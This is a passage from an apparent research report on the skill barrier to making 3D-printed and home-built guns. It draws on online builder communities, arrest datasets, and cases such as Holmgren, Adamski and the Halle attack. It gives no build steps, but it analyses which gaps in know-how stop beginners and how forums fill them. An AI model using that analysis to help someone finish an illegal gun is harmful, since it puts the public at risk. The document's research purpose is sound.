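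The journalist worked in the workshop of Alex Holladay, who tests gun designs and produces video tutorials and written instructions for home builders. Holladay watched the journalist build the pistol and gave guidance on the rifle. The metal parts came from factories. The printer was presumably working when the journalist arrived, and someone who knew the design had probably checked that the parts were compatible. A beginner at home would have to arrange all this before starting the half-hour of assembly.

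An expert who is present can also notice a mistake as it happens, such as a part put in backwards. A manual can list common errors, but readers have to recognise when they have made one, and beginners often don't know what a correct result should look or feel like.

Even with Holladay's help, the pistol's magazine, which holds the ammunition, slipped out. Holladay recognized the fault as minor and said that a little extra gunsmithing would fix it. A beginner working alone might have solved the problem in ten minutes, spent a week on it or concluded that the whole gun was defective. The pistol already worked, but making it reliable still depended on somebody's experience.

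Reason's experiment shows that a person with little relevant experience can assemble a parts-kit gun when the equipment, parts and advice are all good. That is a real change from 2013 and strong evidence against the claim that parts-kit guns need years of training. It doesn't show that the same person could have done it alone, and it provides almost no evidence about the FGC-9, whose builders can't order the metal parts as factory-made gun components. To separate Holladay's contribution from that of the design, other beginners would have to try the same build with only his written instructions or videos.

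Some beginners apparently succeed with remote help. Hays and colleagues repeat one developer's account of a newcomer to an online group who printed a pistol frame within a week of buying a printer. However, a frame is only one part of a pistol, and people are more likely to retell quick successes than abandoned attempts.

### How the barrier changes with time and place

Arguments about whether gunmaking takes skill often go wrong because the two sides have different guns in mind. Officials who remember exploding Liberators and hobbyists who assemble parts-kit pistols can both be right. ATF told government auditors that printing a gun took more technical knowledge than the average person has. That claim was too general, because it may hold for someone making an FGC-9 alone but not for someone assembling a parts-kit pistol beside an expert.

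Printers have also become cheaper. A 3D printer cost around £700 in 2013, and an entry-level model cost about a quarter of that in 2024, according to The Conversation. Hays and colleagues report that by early 2020 a printer costing no more than $200 could make the entire frame or receiver of some semi-automatic guns. Findings about the Liberator on a 2013 printer still hold for that gun and printer, but they are weak evidence about what a beginner could do now.

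The skill barrier can also rise. American companies used to sell kits with an almost finished frame, which spared buyers most of the difficult work. Reason reports that one of them, Polymer80, sold more than 200,000 kits without serial numbers in California alone over six years. In 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could regulate kits that people can complete quickly with common tools. Major sellers shut down, and by Reason's account the market almost disappeared. Someone who would once have finished a kit may now have to learn to use a 3D printer, even though the instructions are as good as before.

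National laws have a similar effect. An American hobbyist can often order the factory parts for a pistol, while a German hobbyist may have to either break the law to get them or make substitutes by hand, which takes more skill. The skill barrier therefore depends on the design, the tools and parts used, and the place and year.

Measured uplift can also become outdated. If a better guide or an easier design appears after a study ends, people working without AI will do better than the study's comparison group did, and the advantage from using the same AI system may shrink.

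## How online communities help builders fix failures

Alex Holladay watched the journalist assemble two guns in a Florida workshop, but most beginners work alone. Where home gunmaking is a crime, they can hardly ask a neighbour for help, so many ask strangers online. Dent, Veilleux-Lepage and Zuppello write in *Risks and Challenges in Online Communities for 3D-Printed Firearms* (2023) that making 3D-printed guns properly takes a certain level of expertise, and that people develop it online.

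Miotto (2021), in *The Role of Online Communities in Supporting 3D-Printed Firearms*, goes further and calls it misleading to describe printed guns as difficult to produce, since online groups now teach the skills through manuals, videos and live question sessions. Miotto mostly shows that this help exists. There is much less evidence on how often it enables a beginner to build a working gun.

### Who does what

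*Conversations related to Ghost Guns on Reddit*, a study by the American research institute RTI, covers four forums about "ghost guns", which are guns without serial numbers. In 2024 the largest, devoted to printed guns, had 107,000 subscribers. The others had 40,000, 31,000 and 5,500, and all four had grown since 2021. One person can subscribe to several forums, so adding these figures could count the same person more than once.

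RTI found that some advanced users brought prototype parts to the forums, asked what might go wrong, and planned to distribute the designs widely once they worked.

Other members build a design before its release. They call this beta testing, a software term for letting outside users try a nearly finished product. *Printing Violence*, published by the American gun-control group Everytown, also describes a community that produces and beta-tests designs. Deterrence Dispensed, the network that Jacob Duygu founded, organised its testing. Basra mentions chat rooms used only for testing, and *3D2A* (2025), from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, mentions a former "Beta" manager.

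A tester who works from draft instructions can find a missing step before the public does. But experienced testers may fill the gap without noticing it, just as expert reviewers do. Beginners would probably find more gaps, although they would also report problems caused by their own mistakes.

Less is known about the people who write the instructions, but their work is valuable enough to cause legal disputes. *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls* (Basra, 2024) describes a feud between Cody Wilson, the Liberator's designer, and a rival group associated with Deterrence Dispensed. Wilson alleged that one of the group's directors had obtained copyrights on several build documents, and in September 2024 a member of the rival camp sued him for copyright infringement. The group had registered a nonprofit corporation with named directors, so at least some of the developers were more formally organised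 than outsiders had thought.

Finally, some members are ordinary builders who want their own gun to work. According to RTI, first-time users often admit they know very little, and others point them to beginner-friendly kits that include all or most of the parts. This advice is useful, but it helps by making the beginner's task easier, much as a better design does.

RTI estimated that 14% of the conversation was about 3D printing, 11% about altering or customising guns, 4% about buying and selling and 3% about build kits. These figures are a poor measure of how much repair advice people exchange. The researchers counted key terms, and at least for build kits they counted only original posts, because comments rarely contained the terms. A reply like "mine did that too, post another picture" could help somebody fix a build but would not appear in the count.

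### A typical exchange

In a typical but invented example, a builder finishes a gun that fires once and then stops working. The builder posts a description of the problem with a photograph.

Members first ask whether the failure happens every time, whether the builder can take another picture from the other side, and whether the builder changed anything in the instructions. The builder did make a change, but hadn't mentioned it because it seemed too small to matter. A member who has seen the same fault before suggests that the change caused it, while another disagrees and suggests a different cause. The builder tries the first suggestion, remakes the part and reports back. The gun may now work, or it may fail in a new way and the questions start again.

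If several people report the same fault, whoever maintains the guide can add a warning, and later readers may never have the problem.

The questions people ask a beginner matter as much as the answer they give, because the beginner's first description often leaves out a fact that the beginner doesn't know is important. The physicists who put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and so used too long a wire, would hardly have mentioned the bench when they asked why their laser didn't work, so somebody had to know to ask about it.

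### What a reply adds to a file

Members of a large Facebook group for printed guns can post a photograph and ask what went wrong, which they can't do with a library book. One of the group's organisers, quoted in Bearing Arms' *Forbes Peers Inside Social Media Groups for 3D Printing Guns and Freaks* (2025), argued that if people can get a book on gunmaking from a library, they should be able to do the same online. This may be right as an argument about free speech, but the comparison leaves out the help that members can get from each other.

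Experienced builders may recognise a fault in a photograph without being able to explain how, much as people recognise a face. In Collins's scheme, this ability is closest to somatic knowledge. Their reply can give a beginner the diagnosis, which is enough for a single repair, but it does not teach the beginner to diagnose the next fault.

Builders also learn from replies which departures from the instructions matter. A guide may present every measurement as equally strict even though some are critical and others barely matter. The British laser builders had this problem when they thought they needed very precise electrodes, and a conversation with the American who used banister rail would have solved it. Most of this knowledge is relational, but some of it is collective, because builders have to agree on what counts as good enough. One group may call a gun finished when it has fired once,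 while another may expect it to survive regular use.

Encouragement often depends on a fact that the beginner lacks, which is how many attempts other people needed. The Lausanne team took about five to ten tries to get each of its six models to fire. A beginner who doesn't know that a third misfire is normal may decide that the gun is hopeless, or that they are. This too is relational knowledge. A guide could include it in one sentence, but designers who want to advertise how easy their gun is to build have a reason to leave it out.

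When a writer corrects the guide, they codify some of what forum members have learned, which also helps people who never post. The correction doesn't reach everyone, because the same files are often on several websites and changing one copy doesn't automatically change the others. Someone who downloaded last year's version may be struggling with a problem that other builders solved months ago.

A photograph posted online can't convey how tightly two parts should fit or how much force is too much. A helper can describe these in words, but the beginner has to learn the feel by handling the parts. Members of Deterrence Dispensed generally could not have somebody guide their hands, as they might in a shared workshop, because its developers did not tell each other their real names or locations, as Ivan T. explained in a podcast that Basra cites.

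Builders can pick up collective knowledge online, because much of the life of these groups takes place there. Somebody who reads and posts for months can learn what the jargon means, which designs have a bad reputation and whose advice to trust. Somebody who asks one question and leaves learns none of this, and may mistake a confident person who has never built anything for an experienced builder. Two of the laser builders Collins studied failed after relying on go-betweens who had no building experience.

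Forums therefore seem best at closing gaps in relational knowledge. Beginners can also draw on other people's somatic knowledge for one problem at a time, but mainly those who stay acquire collective knowledge.

### Who gets in

Basra reports that Deterrence Dispensed began with a few people answering messages that Duygu left under gun designs on Defense Distributed's file-sharing site. It grew from almost 1,000 users in August 2019 to more than 18,000 by October 2023. Much of the growth came from publicity. A November 2020 documentary featuring a masked Duygu had over three million YouTube views by the time of Basra's report. The growth meant that many more people could ask for help, but it doesn't show whether the help was good.

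Moderators discouraged and censored political discussion. Duygu told the documentary's makers that the group "let everybody in" but kicked people out if they "act up". He added that the group had no way to identify extremists who never talked about politics.

This rule keeps arguments out of a hobby forum, but it is a poor way to keep out dangerous people, who can simply stick to technical questions. As JStark1809, Duygu said that the group disliked racists, but he anonymously posted racist abuse and threats of violence on another site. Basra found no sign that he tried to carry out the threats, but a man with his views could have passed his own test by behaving in the group as he did.

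Some members were less discreet. GNET says the former testing manager engages with extremist rhetoric and far-right memes on social media. The anonymous article treats extremism as a common thread in the whole community, but a selection of posts can't support such a broad claim. Basra thinks that the vast majority of hobbyists probably don't intend to use printed guns for terrorism, and that the main danger is existing extremists who find the designs.

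### The Holmgren case

One of those extremists was Jim Holmgren, a 25-year-old Swede who lived alone on a farm near Falköping and had belonged to a Scandinavian neo-Nazi organisation from 2015 to 2018. According to VICE News' *Swedish Police Say They Thwarted Neo-Nazi Bombing and Mass Murder Plot*, this affiliation prevented him from getting a gun licence. He therefore had a stronger reason to make a gun than a hobbyist who already owned several.

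Holmgren bought a 3D printer in January 2021. Basra, drawing on the indictment, reports that Holmgren got his files from the leading printed-gun community and posted actively in its chat rooms, asking how to make guns and explosives. He also took part in rooms reserved for testing unreleased designs. He used three usernames, apparently one after another, and the last one logged 129 visits between June and November 2021. His posts did not reveal his ideology or intentions. The moderators seem to have noticed nothing, and his questions about explosives did not get him removed. VICE News reports that he used pictures of mass murderers as avatars on online forums, but does not make clear whether the gun forum was one of them.

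The Swedish Security Service raided the farm on 4 November 2021. By then Holmgren had tried to make three semi-automatic guns: an FGC-9, a smaller-calibre version of it, and a prototype that volunteers were still testing. Parts for them were scattered around the house. He had also experimented with several simpler designs. Police found a revolver, chemicals, far-right documents and what they considered a manifesto.

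After ten months, Holmgren had one working printed gun, a plastic pistol whose reliability is unknown. The local newspaper Skaraborgs Nyheter reported that it worked as a firearm when investigators test-fired it, as did the revolver. His semi-automatic guns existed only as parts. The court treated them as unfinished and convicted him of preparing a serious weapons offence, reasoning that the completed guns would have been especially dangerous.

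The Local's *Far right extremist jailed in Sweden for home bomb factory* (2022) reports that the district court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison on 22 July 2022. The court also convicted him of completed weapons offences and of breaking the laws on explosive and flammable materials. It acquitted him of preparing to cause an explosion because it found that he could have made explosive devices but had no concrete plans to set one off. He seems to have appealed, since Basra dates the sentence to September 2022 and cites an October newspaper headline saying the Supreme Court had turned him away.

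Holmgren was arrested before he finished any of the three semi-automatics, and he might have finished one the following week, or never. The case therefore doesn't prove that a motivated person with expert help can't make a semi-automatic gun. A faulty design is an unlikely explanation for the unfinished FGC-9, since Dent and colleagues report that the improved version fired 2,000 rounds without failing in Dutch police tests. Lack of skill is a reasonable guess, but Holmgren was also occupied with explosives and was working on several guns at once, one of them a prototype that might not have worked for anybody. Forensic psychiatrists also concluded that he had a psychiatric disorder at the time of the raid.

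The pistol is evidence for the opposite view, because he did get a printed gun to fire, but it doesn't show that the forum was responsible. Nobody has published which faults he asked about or whether the answers helped, and he might have made the same pistol from the files alone.

### When platforms remove the help

If the communities' help matters, removing it should leave more beginners stuck. Platforms have removed these communities several times, but the communities have usually moved elsewhere.

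Deterrence Dispensed grew out of such a disruption. In 2018, Defense Distributed's file-sharing site had long outages, and police arrested Wilson on an unrelated charge. Basra writes that this left supporters of printed guns in limbo, and Duygu described his network as picking up where Defense Distributed had left off. The network used the messaging service Keybase until Keybase barred gun content, then moved to another service and kept growing. It continued after Duygu died in July 2021, shortly after police had searched his flat and questioned him.

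Bans on individuals have worked no better. Reddit banned Ivan T. under an earlier username, and he returned as "Ivan the Troll". Twitter also banned him, and he came back under another name. Basra found instructional videos for parts of the FGC-9 still on YouTube, although the company had removed other creators' videos that apparently contained no instructions. Dent and colleagues warn that such policies push the communities to less monitored parts of the internet, where their activity is harder to see.

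The largest test so far is Reddit's ban of its biggest printed-gun forum, which had 107,000 subscribers in 2024. The ban was in force by mid-October 2025. It is separate from a broader rule that Reddit introduced on 9 October. Weingarten (2025) writes in *Reddit Bans Subreddits where Gun Parts and or Accessories are Traded* that the rule barred users from selling or trading gun parts and accessories with each other, and also covered specific instructions for making them, such as printing files.

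Bearing Arms reported that by the middle of that month, the Facebook group whose organiser made the library comparison had more than 60,000 members. Some may have come from Reddit, but others may have joined long before or belonged to both, so the figure doesn't show how many people moved. Even a complete count of members wouldn't show whether beginners still got useful answers.

A community can survive a ban and still become less helpful. When a platform deletes a forum, years of solved problems may disappear with it, including answers that beginners used to find without posting. The best helpers may scatter across several new groups. Keen builders will probably follow them, but mildly curious people may not. If so, bans would reduce the number of casual builders more than the number of determined ones. Holmgren, who went through three usernames in less than a year, was one of the determined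 builders.

That is only a guess. Testing it would require comparing how often similar beginners finished a working gun before and after a ban, while designs, printers and laws stayed much the same. The membership figures show that removing a forum rarely ends a community, but they don't measure how much each builder loses.

### Who is missing from the forums

A serious problem with forum evidence is that people choose whether to post. Suppose 100 beginners try to build a gun, and 60 give up without telling anyone. The other 40 ask for help, and 30 of them build a working gun. A researcher reading the forum would see a 75% success rate, when the true rate is 30%.

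People also like to show off. RTI found users displaying guns they had made, which prompted others to ask about the parts. Few people post photos of failed prints they have given up on.

The bias can also run the other way. People whose guns work the first time have no reason to start a help thread, so those threads describe more trouble than the average build involves. This bias may be especially common with parts-kit guns. A researcher could overestimate how often builds fail by looking only at requests for help, or underestimate it by looking only at finished guns.

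RTI found that forum subscribers were often also active in general gun forums, so many probably own factory-made guns and build for fun. Dent and colleagues note that some hobbyists are attracted by the technical challenge and might otherwise have built a clock. Such people may enjoy spending a week finding a fault. Someone who simply wants a weapon may have less patience or a stronger reason to continue, and we can't tell which from the hobbyists' persistence.

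The same problem makes it hard to measure how much the help achieves. Builders who post repeatedly get more advice and may succeed more often, but they are also the ones who would have kept trying without it. Comparing them with builders who posted once and disappeared would confuse the effect of advice with the effect of persistence.

These objections mean that forum posts can't be used to estimate a success rate, but they weaken the claim that published files leave gaps other people can fill much less. Even a biased sample of help threads can show that some builders fail even when they have the instructions, and that a stranger sometimes finds the cause from a description and a photograph.

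Police searches show what a person has made rather than what that person chose to post. In his messages, Holmgren appeared to be an active member who helped test new designs, but the printed guns at his farm amounted to one working pistol and a lot of parts. Searches also have a selection bias, since they cover only people who attracted attention.

Researchers could learn more from the forums by following every newcomer for the same length of time after their first request for help, including those who stop posting. They would treat silence as an unknown outcome, because people leave both when they give up and when their gun works. If 30 out of 100 newcomers report a working gun, 10 say they have quit and 60 go silent, the success rate could be anything from 30% to 90%. That range is too wide to be very useful, and it still excludes builders who never asked for help.

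## Arrest and seizure records: from files to working guns

Swedish police searched Jim Holmgren's farm and learned how far he had got, which he had not revealed in his forum posts. Researchers have collected many similar cases from news reports, court papers and police statements. The researchers did not set out to measure how often people succeed in making a gun, but their figures are easy to mistake for success or failure rates.

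### What the datasets count

The smallest dataset covers 35 cases worldwide, from January 2017 to 1 June 2024, in which right-wing extremists showed a clear intention to use 3D printing to make a gun or an accessory. Having the design files could be enough to qualify, and 12 cases involved only files. The other 23 were probably all attempts to make or acquire a printed gun. The published count of attempts is 22 in one place and 23 in others, but only 23 brings the total to 35.

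Some of those attempts were to buy a gun. One British 17-year-old asked an undercover officer for an FGC-9 or, failing that, a sawn-off shotgun. His case is relevant to a study of extremists and guns, but it is not evidence of whether he could have made a gun himself.

Schaufelbühl and colleagues searched police and media reports for illegal activity involving printed guns, whatever the motive, and found 186 cases between 2014 and August 2023. In 164 of them, authorities seized guns, parts or equipment. Eight involved someone firing a gun, four were offers for sale, three were guns handed in through state buybacks, and seven fitted none of these categories. The researchers did not consider whether the guns worked, so a seized gun could be anything from a reliable weapon to one that could not fire.

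The eight shootings are also not a count of working printed guns. Two involved factory-made guns that a printed part had converted to automatic fire, and a printed gun that someone tested at home and put away would probably appear only as a seizure.

Dass (2024), in *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, found 165 cases between 2013 and March 2024, counting any report of an arrest, a raid or the discovery of a printed gun or component. Of these, 60% were ordinary crime and 15% were linked to terrorism. The two collections cover similar years and rely on similar reports, so they probably share many cases, and adding their totals would count the shared cases twice.

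*Buy It, Steal It, Print It* (Pauwels and Herbach, 2024) covers 118 cases from January 2019 to April 2024 in which right-wing extremists in Europe had, used or tried to get firearms of any kind. Pauwels and Herbach could establish where the guns came from in 95 cases. Privately made guns, including factory-made ones that suspects had converted or reactivated, featured in 31. Seventeen involved 3D printing, from looking up designs to trying to make a gun, and in ten of those the suspect produced a gun or at least some components.

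Printing played a part in only 18% of the extremist cases with a known source. Other extremists had sport-shooting licences, bought from smugglers or took a relative's gun. This may be because most people who want a gun don't need to make one, or because extremists believe printing is too hard.

| Dataset | Period | Cases | What qualifies as a case | Evidence about working guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
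| Right-wing extremists, worldwide | 2017 to June 2024 | 35 | Intent to print a gun or accessory; files can be enough | 12 had files only; no total for guns that fired |
| Schaufelbühl and colleagues | 2014 to August 2023 | 186 | Illegal activity with printed guns or parts, plus buybacks | 8 shootings; not considered for seized guns |
| Dass | 2013 to March 2024 | 165 | Arrest, raid or discovery of a printed gun or part | 1 gun fired in 20 far-right cases |
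| Pauwels and Herbach | 2019 to April 2024 | 118 | European right-wing extremists with guns from any source | 10 made a printed gun or component |

The number of home-built guns reaching the police has risen quickly. In Ontario, police sent five privately made guns of all kinds to the province's tracing programme in 2020 and 213 in 2023. Dutch police had seized almost no printed guns before 2021 but found guns or parts in 14 investigations that year, according to *Dutch Police Confirm Increase in 3D Printed Guns* (2022). These increases don't show that builders have become more successful, because the number of failed attempts is unknown for every year. Schaufelbühl and colleagues also think that part of the rise in their own figures came from police forces publicising more cases.

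### How far people had got

Daniel Harris, a British teenager whose online videos the Buffalo attacker praised, tried to print a gun but made nothing resembling one. A court still convicted him of encouraging terrorism and of possessing material for terrorist purposes.

In *R v Brogan Stewart and Marco Pitzettu and Christopher Ringrose*, Cutts (2025) sentenced three British neo-Nazis whose group had discussed attacking an Islamic education centre in Leeds. Ringrose had printed one component of a semi-automatic gun and was still looking for other parts in late January 2024, shortly before his arrest. Pitzettu, one of the group's two "armourers", said he could weld and forge blades, but he had not come close to making a gun. The group had existed for only about two months, so his lack of progress is weak evidence that his workshop skills would not have been enough.

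The police in this case found one component, but Dass, who relied mainly on published reports, writes that they found a printed FGC-9. The error arose somewhere between the search and the database.

In a similar case, police in Santa Rosa, California, arrested a 14-year-old at school in February 2024. Lothe writes in an article for the Middlebury Institute that the boy produced semi-automatic firearms in his bedroom. But according to the same article, the police search found a printer, ammunition and the frame of one unfinished pistol. He may have made other guns, but Lothe's account of the search includes no evidence of any.

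Lothe also reconstructs the steps the boy probably took and concludes that making such a gun requires minimal technical expertise. The reconstruction is good evidence that a minor can easily buy a printer and find the files, but much weaker evidence that assembly is easy, because police arrested the boy before he had finished the frame.

When police arrested Dean Morrice in Somerset in August 2020, he had a 3D printer and was apparently trying to build a weapon. A senior officer, quoted in Counter Terrorism Policing South East's *Extreme right-wing terrorist sentenced to 23 years*, said the weapon was "not viable in the current state" but could have become viable in the hands of someone with the right capability. The arrest left it unknown whether Morrice had that capability.

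Some people did finish building their guns. Police in Adelaide found an FGC-9 that a local man had made, and a four-man neo-Nazi cell in Finland filmed its members trying out their guns. In Germany, the founder of an armed group opposed to pandemic restrictions tried to sell an FGC-9 to an undercover officer.

Sellers matter because one capable builder can supply many people who couldn't make a gun themselves. In November 2021, Dutch police raided a house where nine printers were producing gun parts and found dozens of finished parts. A customer of such a workshop would need money and a contact, but no gunmaking skill.

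Even a finished gun may be unreliable. Dutch police concluded this about the most common variant after test-firing guns they had seized and others they had built themselves. *Dutch Police Confirm Increase in 3D Printed Guns* attributes the unreliability mainly to production errors and material failure. Production errors suggest that the builder lacked skill, but the material could fail even if an expert built the gun.

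Neither that report nor Security Management's *Politie ziet steeds meer zelfgemaakte 3D wapens* names the variant or reports how often each fault occurred. The finding seems to conflict with the Dutch police test in which an improved FGC-9 fired 2,000 rounds without failing. The most common variant may have been a different gun, or the same design may work well only when built carefully.

### What "nearly finished" means

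In July 2021 officers from Britain's National Crime Agency found a partly finished printed pistol on David Boylett's coffee table in Telford. The agency reported that he was 15 minutes away from a fully functioning gun. But according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Telford man sentenced for 3D-printing illegal firearm*, 15 minutes of work would have produced only an illegal component, and a viable gun would have needed further work, which could have taken an hour or a month.

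Zoe Watts, a former police community support officer in Lincoln, had parts for two printed guns when police searched her home in December 2024. One gun was "only a single piece away from being functional", according to *Daring AM*, an article on the trade news site 3DPrint.com. But Luck, reporting for the radio station LBC, writes that police firearms experts completed a gun from her parts and it still could not fire a projectile without further modification. If both accounts describe the same gun, somebody would have had to find and correct another fault as well as adding the missing piece.

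Jack Robinson, a young neo-Nazi from Portsmouth, seems to have come closer to succeeding. The BBC's *Man jailed for 3D-printed gun and terror offences* reports that the court heard his gun was unfinished but "very close to completion". Scottish Legal News adds that an expert tested the printed parts, found that they all worked and judged the gun capable of killing.

The most detailed case is that of Robert Adamski, whose London flat police searched in July 2024. His printer was making the second-to-last plastic part of an FGC-9. A printed single-shot pistol, held together with cotton buds, lay on his desk. He had no ammunition and none of the metal parts for either gun. When a police laboratory added the metal parts, both guns could fire. The judge concluded from Adamski's messages and online searches for parts that he would have completed both guns if the police had not stopped him (May,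 2026, *R v Robert Adamski*, sentencing remarks).

The laboratory result shows that Adamski's printing was good enough, but not that he could have finished the gun, because the experts supplied the metal parts and did the assembly, and metalwork is what makes an FGC-9 difficult to build. May's conclusion rests on Adamski's intent and persistence, which are sensible things for a court to consider but don't show that he had the necessary metalworking skill.

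Defendants often give a harmless explanation for what police found. Adamski said the guns were controllers for video games, Ringrose said his was for display, and Watts said she was making toys. Muswere said he was printing props for a university film, according to Police Professional's *First UK conviction for firearms manufacture using a 3D printer*. Courts generally did not believe them. Still, defendants have a reason to describe a gun as a prop, while police and prosecutors have a reason to describe it as nearly finished, and both biases carry over into datasets built from news reports.

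### Why 12 out of 35 is not a failure rate

In the dataset of 35 extremist cases, 12 (34%) involved only files. This does not necessarily mean that about a third of people who get the files fail to make a gun.

However, many of those 12 may never have tried. Someone can collect gun designs as propaganda, out of curiosity or for a plan they never start. In August 2022 the Dutch justice minister told parliament that far from everyone with such files would be able to print a gun or intend to (*Vragen van de leden Ellian en Michon-Derkzen*, 2022). A count of people with files can't separate ability from intention.

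The other 23 cases were not all successes either. They include Harris, who made nothing like a gun, and the teenager who wanted to buy one. So 34% is not a failure rate, because Harris would then count as a success.

The law also affects who appears in the data. British prosecutors readily use terrorism law against extremists who have gun files, even those who have printed nothing. In the Netherlands in 2022, having the files was not in itself an offence, so a Dutch extremist with the same files might never have entered the records.

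This probably helps to explain why Britain has nine of the 35 cases, more than any other country. But it doesn't seem to have raised the share of cases that involve only files, which is 33% in Britain (three of nine) and 35% elsewhere (nine of 26). With such small numbers, one or two more cases could change that comparison.

As in Basra's nine cases, the largest gap is the lack of data on people who quietly gave up and people who finished a gun without being caught. The first omission makes gunmaking look easier than it is, and the second makes it look harder.

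### How much the interrupted attempts matter

Dass classes 19 far-right cases as failures because police intervened before the suspect had fired a gun. Only one case counts as a success, a success rate of 5%. But Dass suggests that good police work may explain the high number of failures. If so, most of the 19 are censored cases, whose outcome is unknown, rather than failures.

The count of one success may be too low. Dass's cases include the Finnish cell, whose members had filmed themselves trying out their guns before the police exposed them. Roughly a fifth of the far-right cases involved no manufacturing, so they were not attempts to make a gun.

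The table below does not correct for those problems. It shows how the estimate changes with different assumptions about the 19 interrupted cases and about people the police never noticed. The numbers of those people are invented.

| Assumption | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 would have failed | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 9 of the 19 would have succeeded | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| All 19 would have succeeded | 20 | 20 | 100% |
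| 9 would have succeeded, and 80 other people gave up unnoticed | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 9 would have succeeded, and 20 other people succeeded unnoticed | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| 9 would have succeeded, 80 gave up unnoticed and 20 succeeded unnoticed | 30 | 120 | 25% |

The 20 police cases are compatible with almost any success rate. Collecting more cases like these would not help much, because each new arrest would add another unknown outcome.

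Survival analysis is a standard statistical method for handling interrupted attempts. It counts each person only for as long as somebody could observe them. Suppose ten people start building guns. Two finish in the first month, and police then arrest three others. One of the remaining five finishes in the second month.

Treating the arrested builders as failures gives three successes out of ten, or 30%. Survival analysis instead multiplies each month's chance of not finishing. Eight of ten did not finish in the first month, and four of the five still building did not finish in the second. Since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the estimated chance of finishing within two months is 36%.

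This method requires knowing when each person started, which case reports rarely include. It also makes the doubtful assumption that people the police arrest would otherwise have done about as well as those who carry on. Ordering parts, asking questions online and test-firing a gun can all attract attention, so police may tend to catch people who are close to finishing. But people who are careless about secrecy may also be careless builders, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

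### Why police find some types of gun more than others

Schaufelbühl and colleagues found parts-kit guns in 87 cases, hybrids in 64 and fully printed guns in 14. Each case counts once for each type of gun found, so a workshop with 30 identical pistols counts once, and a search that turned up two types counts under both.

Differences in skill do not explain this pattern well. Experts rate fully printed guns as the easiest to make, yet police find them least often. Builders seem willing to do harder work for a more reliable gun. Police may also mistake some fully printed guns for toys and not count them.

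Legal access to parts seems to matter more than ease of building. Most of the parts-kit guns turned up in the United States, where builders can easily buy the parts they don't print. In Europe and Oceania, where the law often restricts those parts, hybrids were the most common type, even though they require more metalwork.

Law and the availability of parts are hard to separate, because the law largely determines what shops can sell. North America accounts for 110 of the 186 cases, so parts-kit guns lead the overall totals partly because so many of the cases are American.

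Skill may matter more when people choose between designs of the same type. The FGC-9 appeared in 46 of the 64 hybrid cases and in at least 15 of the 23 attempts in the extremist dataset. None of the 35 extremist cases involved the more complicated designs that fire larger ammunition. The FGC-9's long guide probably attracts beginners. But it is also by far the most famous hybrid, so some people may choose it because they have never heard of another.

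The evidence is mixed on whether people print guns because they can't get ordinary ones. If they do, cases should be more common where gun laws are strict. Schaufelbühl and colleagues' figures imply about 1 reported case per million people in Canada, 0.6 in Australia and 0.2 in the United States, which fits this explanation. But most European countries have strict laws and fewer than 0.1 cases per million. In the extremist dataset, at least six of the 23 attempts involved people who already had factory-made guns, so they were not printing for lack of any other weapon.

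Differences in reporting could explain some of this. Police in North America publicise their seizures more often than police in Europe, and the researchers searched mainly in English, German, Spanish and French. The American figures also leave out most people who build a gun at home, successfully or not, because they break no law and so don't appear in a collection of illegal cases.

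## Home-built guns in attacks and wars

Police usually find a home-built gun before anyone has fired it at another person, so arrest records contain little about how such guns perform in use. Attacks and wars provide some evidence of this, but they are also a selective sample, because a gun that never worked in the workshop is rarely used in an attack.

### The Halle attack

On 9 October 2019, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, a 27-year-old German named Stephan Balliet tried to force his way into the synagogue in Halle while 51 people were inside. He streamed the attack live from a camera on his helmet. He had just posted documents online that listed three aims. The first was to prove that improvised weapons were viable, and the last was to kill people.

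The Halle attacker never got into the synagogue. DW's *Halle synagogue attacker sentenced to life in prison* attributes this largely to the locked outer gates, which his homemade guns and explosives could not breach. He shot dead Jana L., a 40-year-old passer-by, and then Kevin S., a 20-year-old painter eating lunch in a kebab shop. Between the two killings he aimed at someone who had stopped to help Jana L., but his gun jammed several times and that person survived. He later shot and seriously injured two more people while trying to take their car.

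At the trial in 2020, experts from Germany's federal criminal police described tests comparing three of the homemade guns with factory-made ones, according to democ's *Expert Report Regarding the Weapons Used*. All three homemade guns could kill, and two had an effect in the same range as the factory guns. But the comparison measured what happens when a bullet leaves the barrel, and Balliet's main problem was that his gun kept jamming.

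Three weeks later another police expert told the court that two of the guns had not worked in tests. According to democ's *The Accused was Hoarding Weapon Parts for Years*, Balliet objected that he had tested them successfully, although he had earlier denied testing anything. He then said he had fired every weapon once with live ammunition in his father's shed and had never practised on a target. He was keen to appear knowledgeable, so his account may be inaccurate, but it would help explain the jams.

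If it is accurate, Balliet knew that his guns worked but had almost no idea whether they were reliable. If a gun jams on one shot in five, a single test shot will go well 80% of the time, while a ten-shot test will produce at least one jam 89% of the time.

Balliet's project lasted at least four years. Investigators traced suspicious orders back to 2012 and showed that parts he had collected by 2015 ended up in the guns. He may have practised for only a small part of that time, however. He had served as a conscript in the German army, so he had some experience with guns, though he may have been new to making them. The evidence from the trial doesn't show whether the jams came from his workmanship or from the designs.

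### Printed parts in the Halle guns

Reports soon after the attack differed on how much Balliet had printed. The Independent, citing documents it had seen, reported that he took one plastic weapon to the attack and had made several more. Researchers at King's College London, who had seen his documents and the footage, told the trade site 3D Printing Industry that some of his guns involved more printing than others but that none was entirely printed. The site concluded that he had not used a printed gun in the killings. HSToday quotes law enforcement agencies calling the printed parts "non-essential".

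Basra later clarified that the gun Balliet mainly used had only one small printed part, which was cosmetic. Other guns he had made, including a submachine gun based on Philip Luty's design, had more printed parts. The early reports were right that he could print gun parts, but printing contributed almost nothing to his main gun.

Halle nevertheless became the standard example of an attack with a printed gun. *Assessing the Impact of 3D-Printed Weapons on the Violent Extremist Milieu* (Dass, 2023) called it the only terrorist attack to have used 3D-printed weapons. Eight months later, *3D-Printed Weapons and the Far-Right* (Dass, 2023) listed 16 far-right cases involving printed guns and classed only Halle as even marginally successful. Halle is probably also the single success in Dass's 2024 count. If so, the only success in the data on printed guns was an attack with homemade metal guns,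 and researchers studying what printing adds should leave it out.

### The killings of Shinzo Abe and Brian Thompson

On 8 July 2022 Tetsuya Yamagami killed Shinzo Abe, a former Japanese prime minister, with a homemade gun while Abe was giving a campaign speech in Nara. Yamagami's mother had donated so much to the Unification Church that she went bankrupt, and he wanted to strike at the church.

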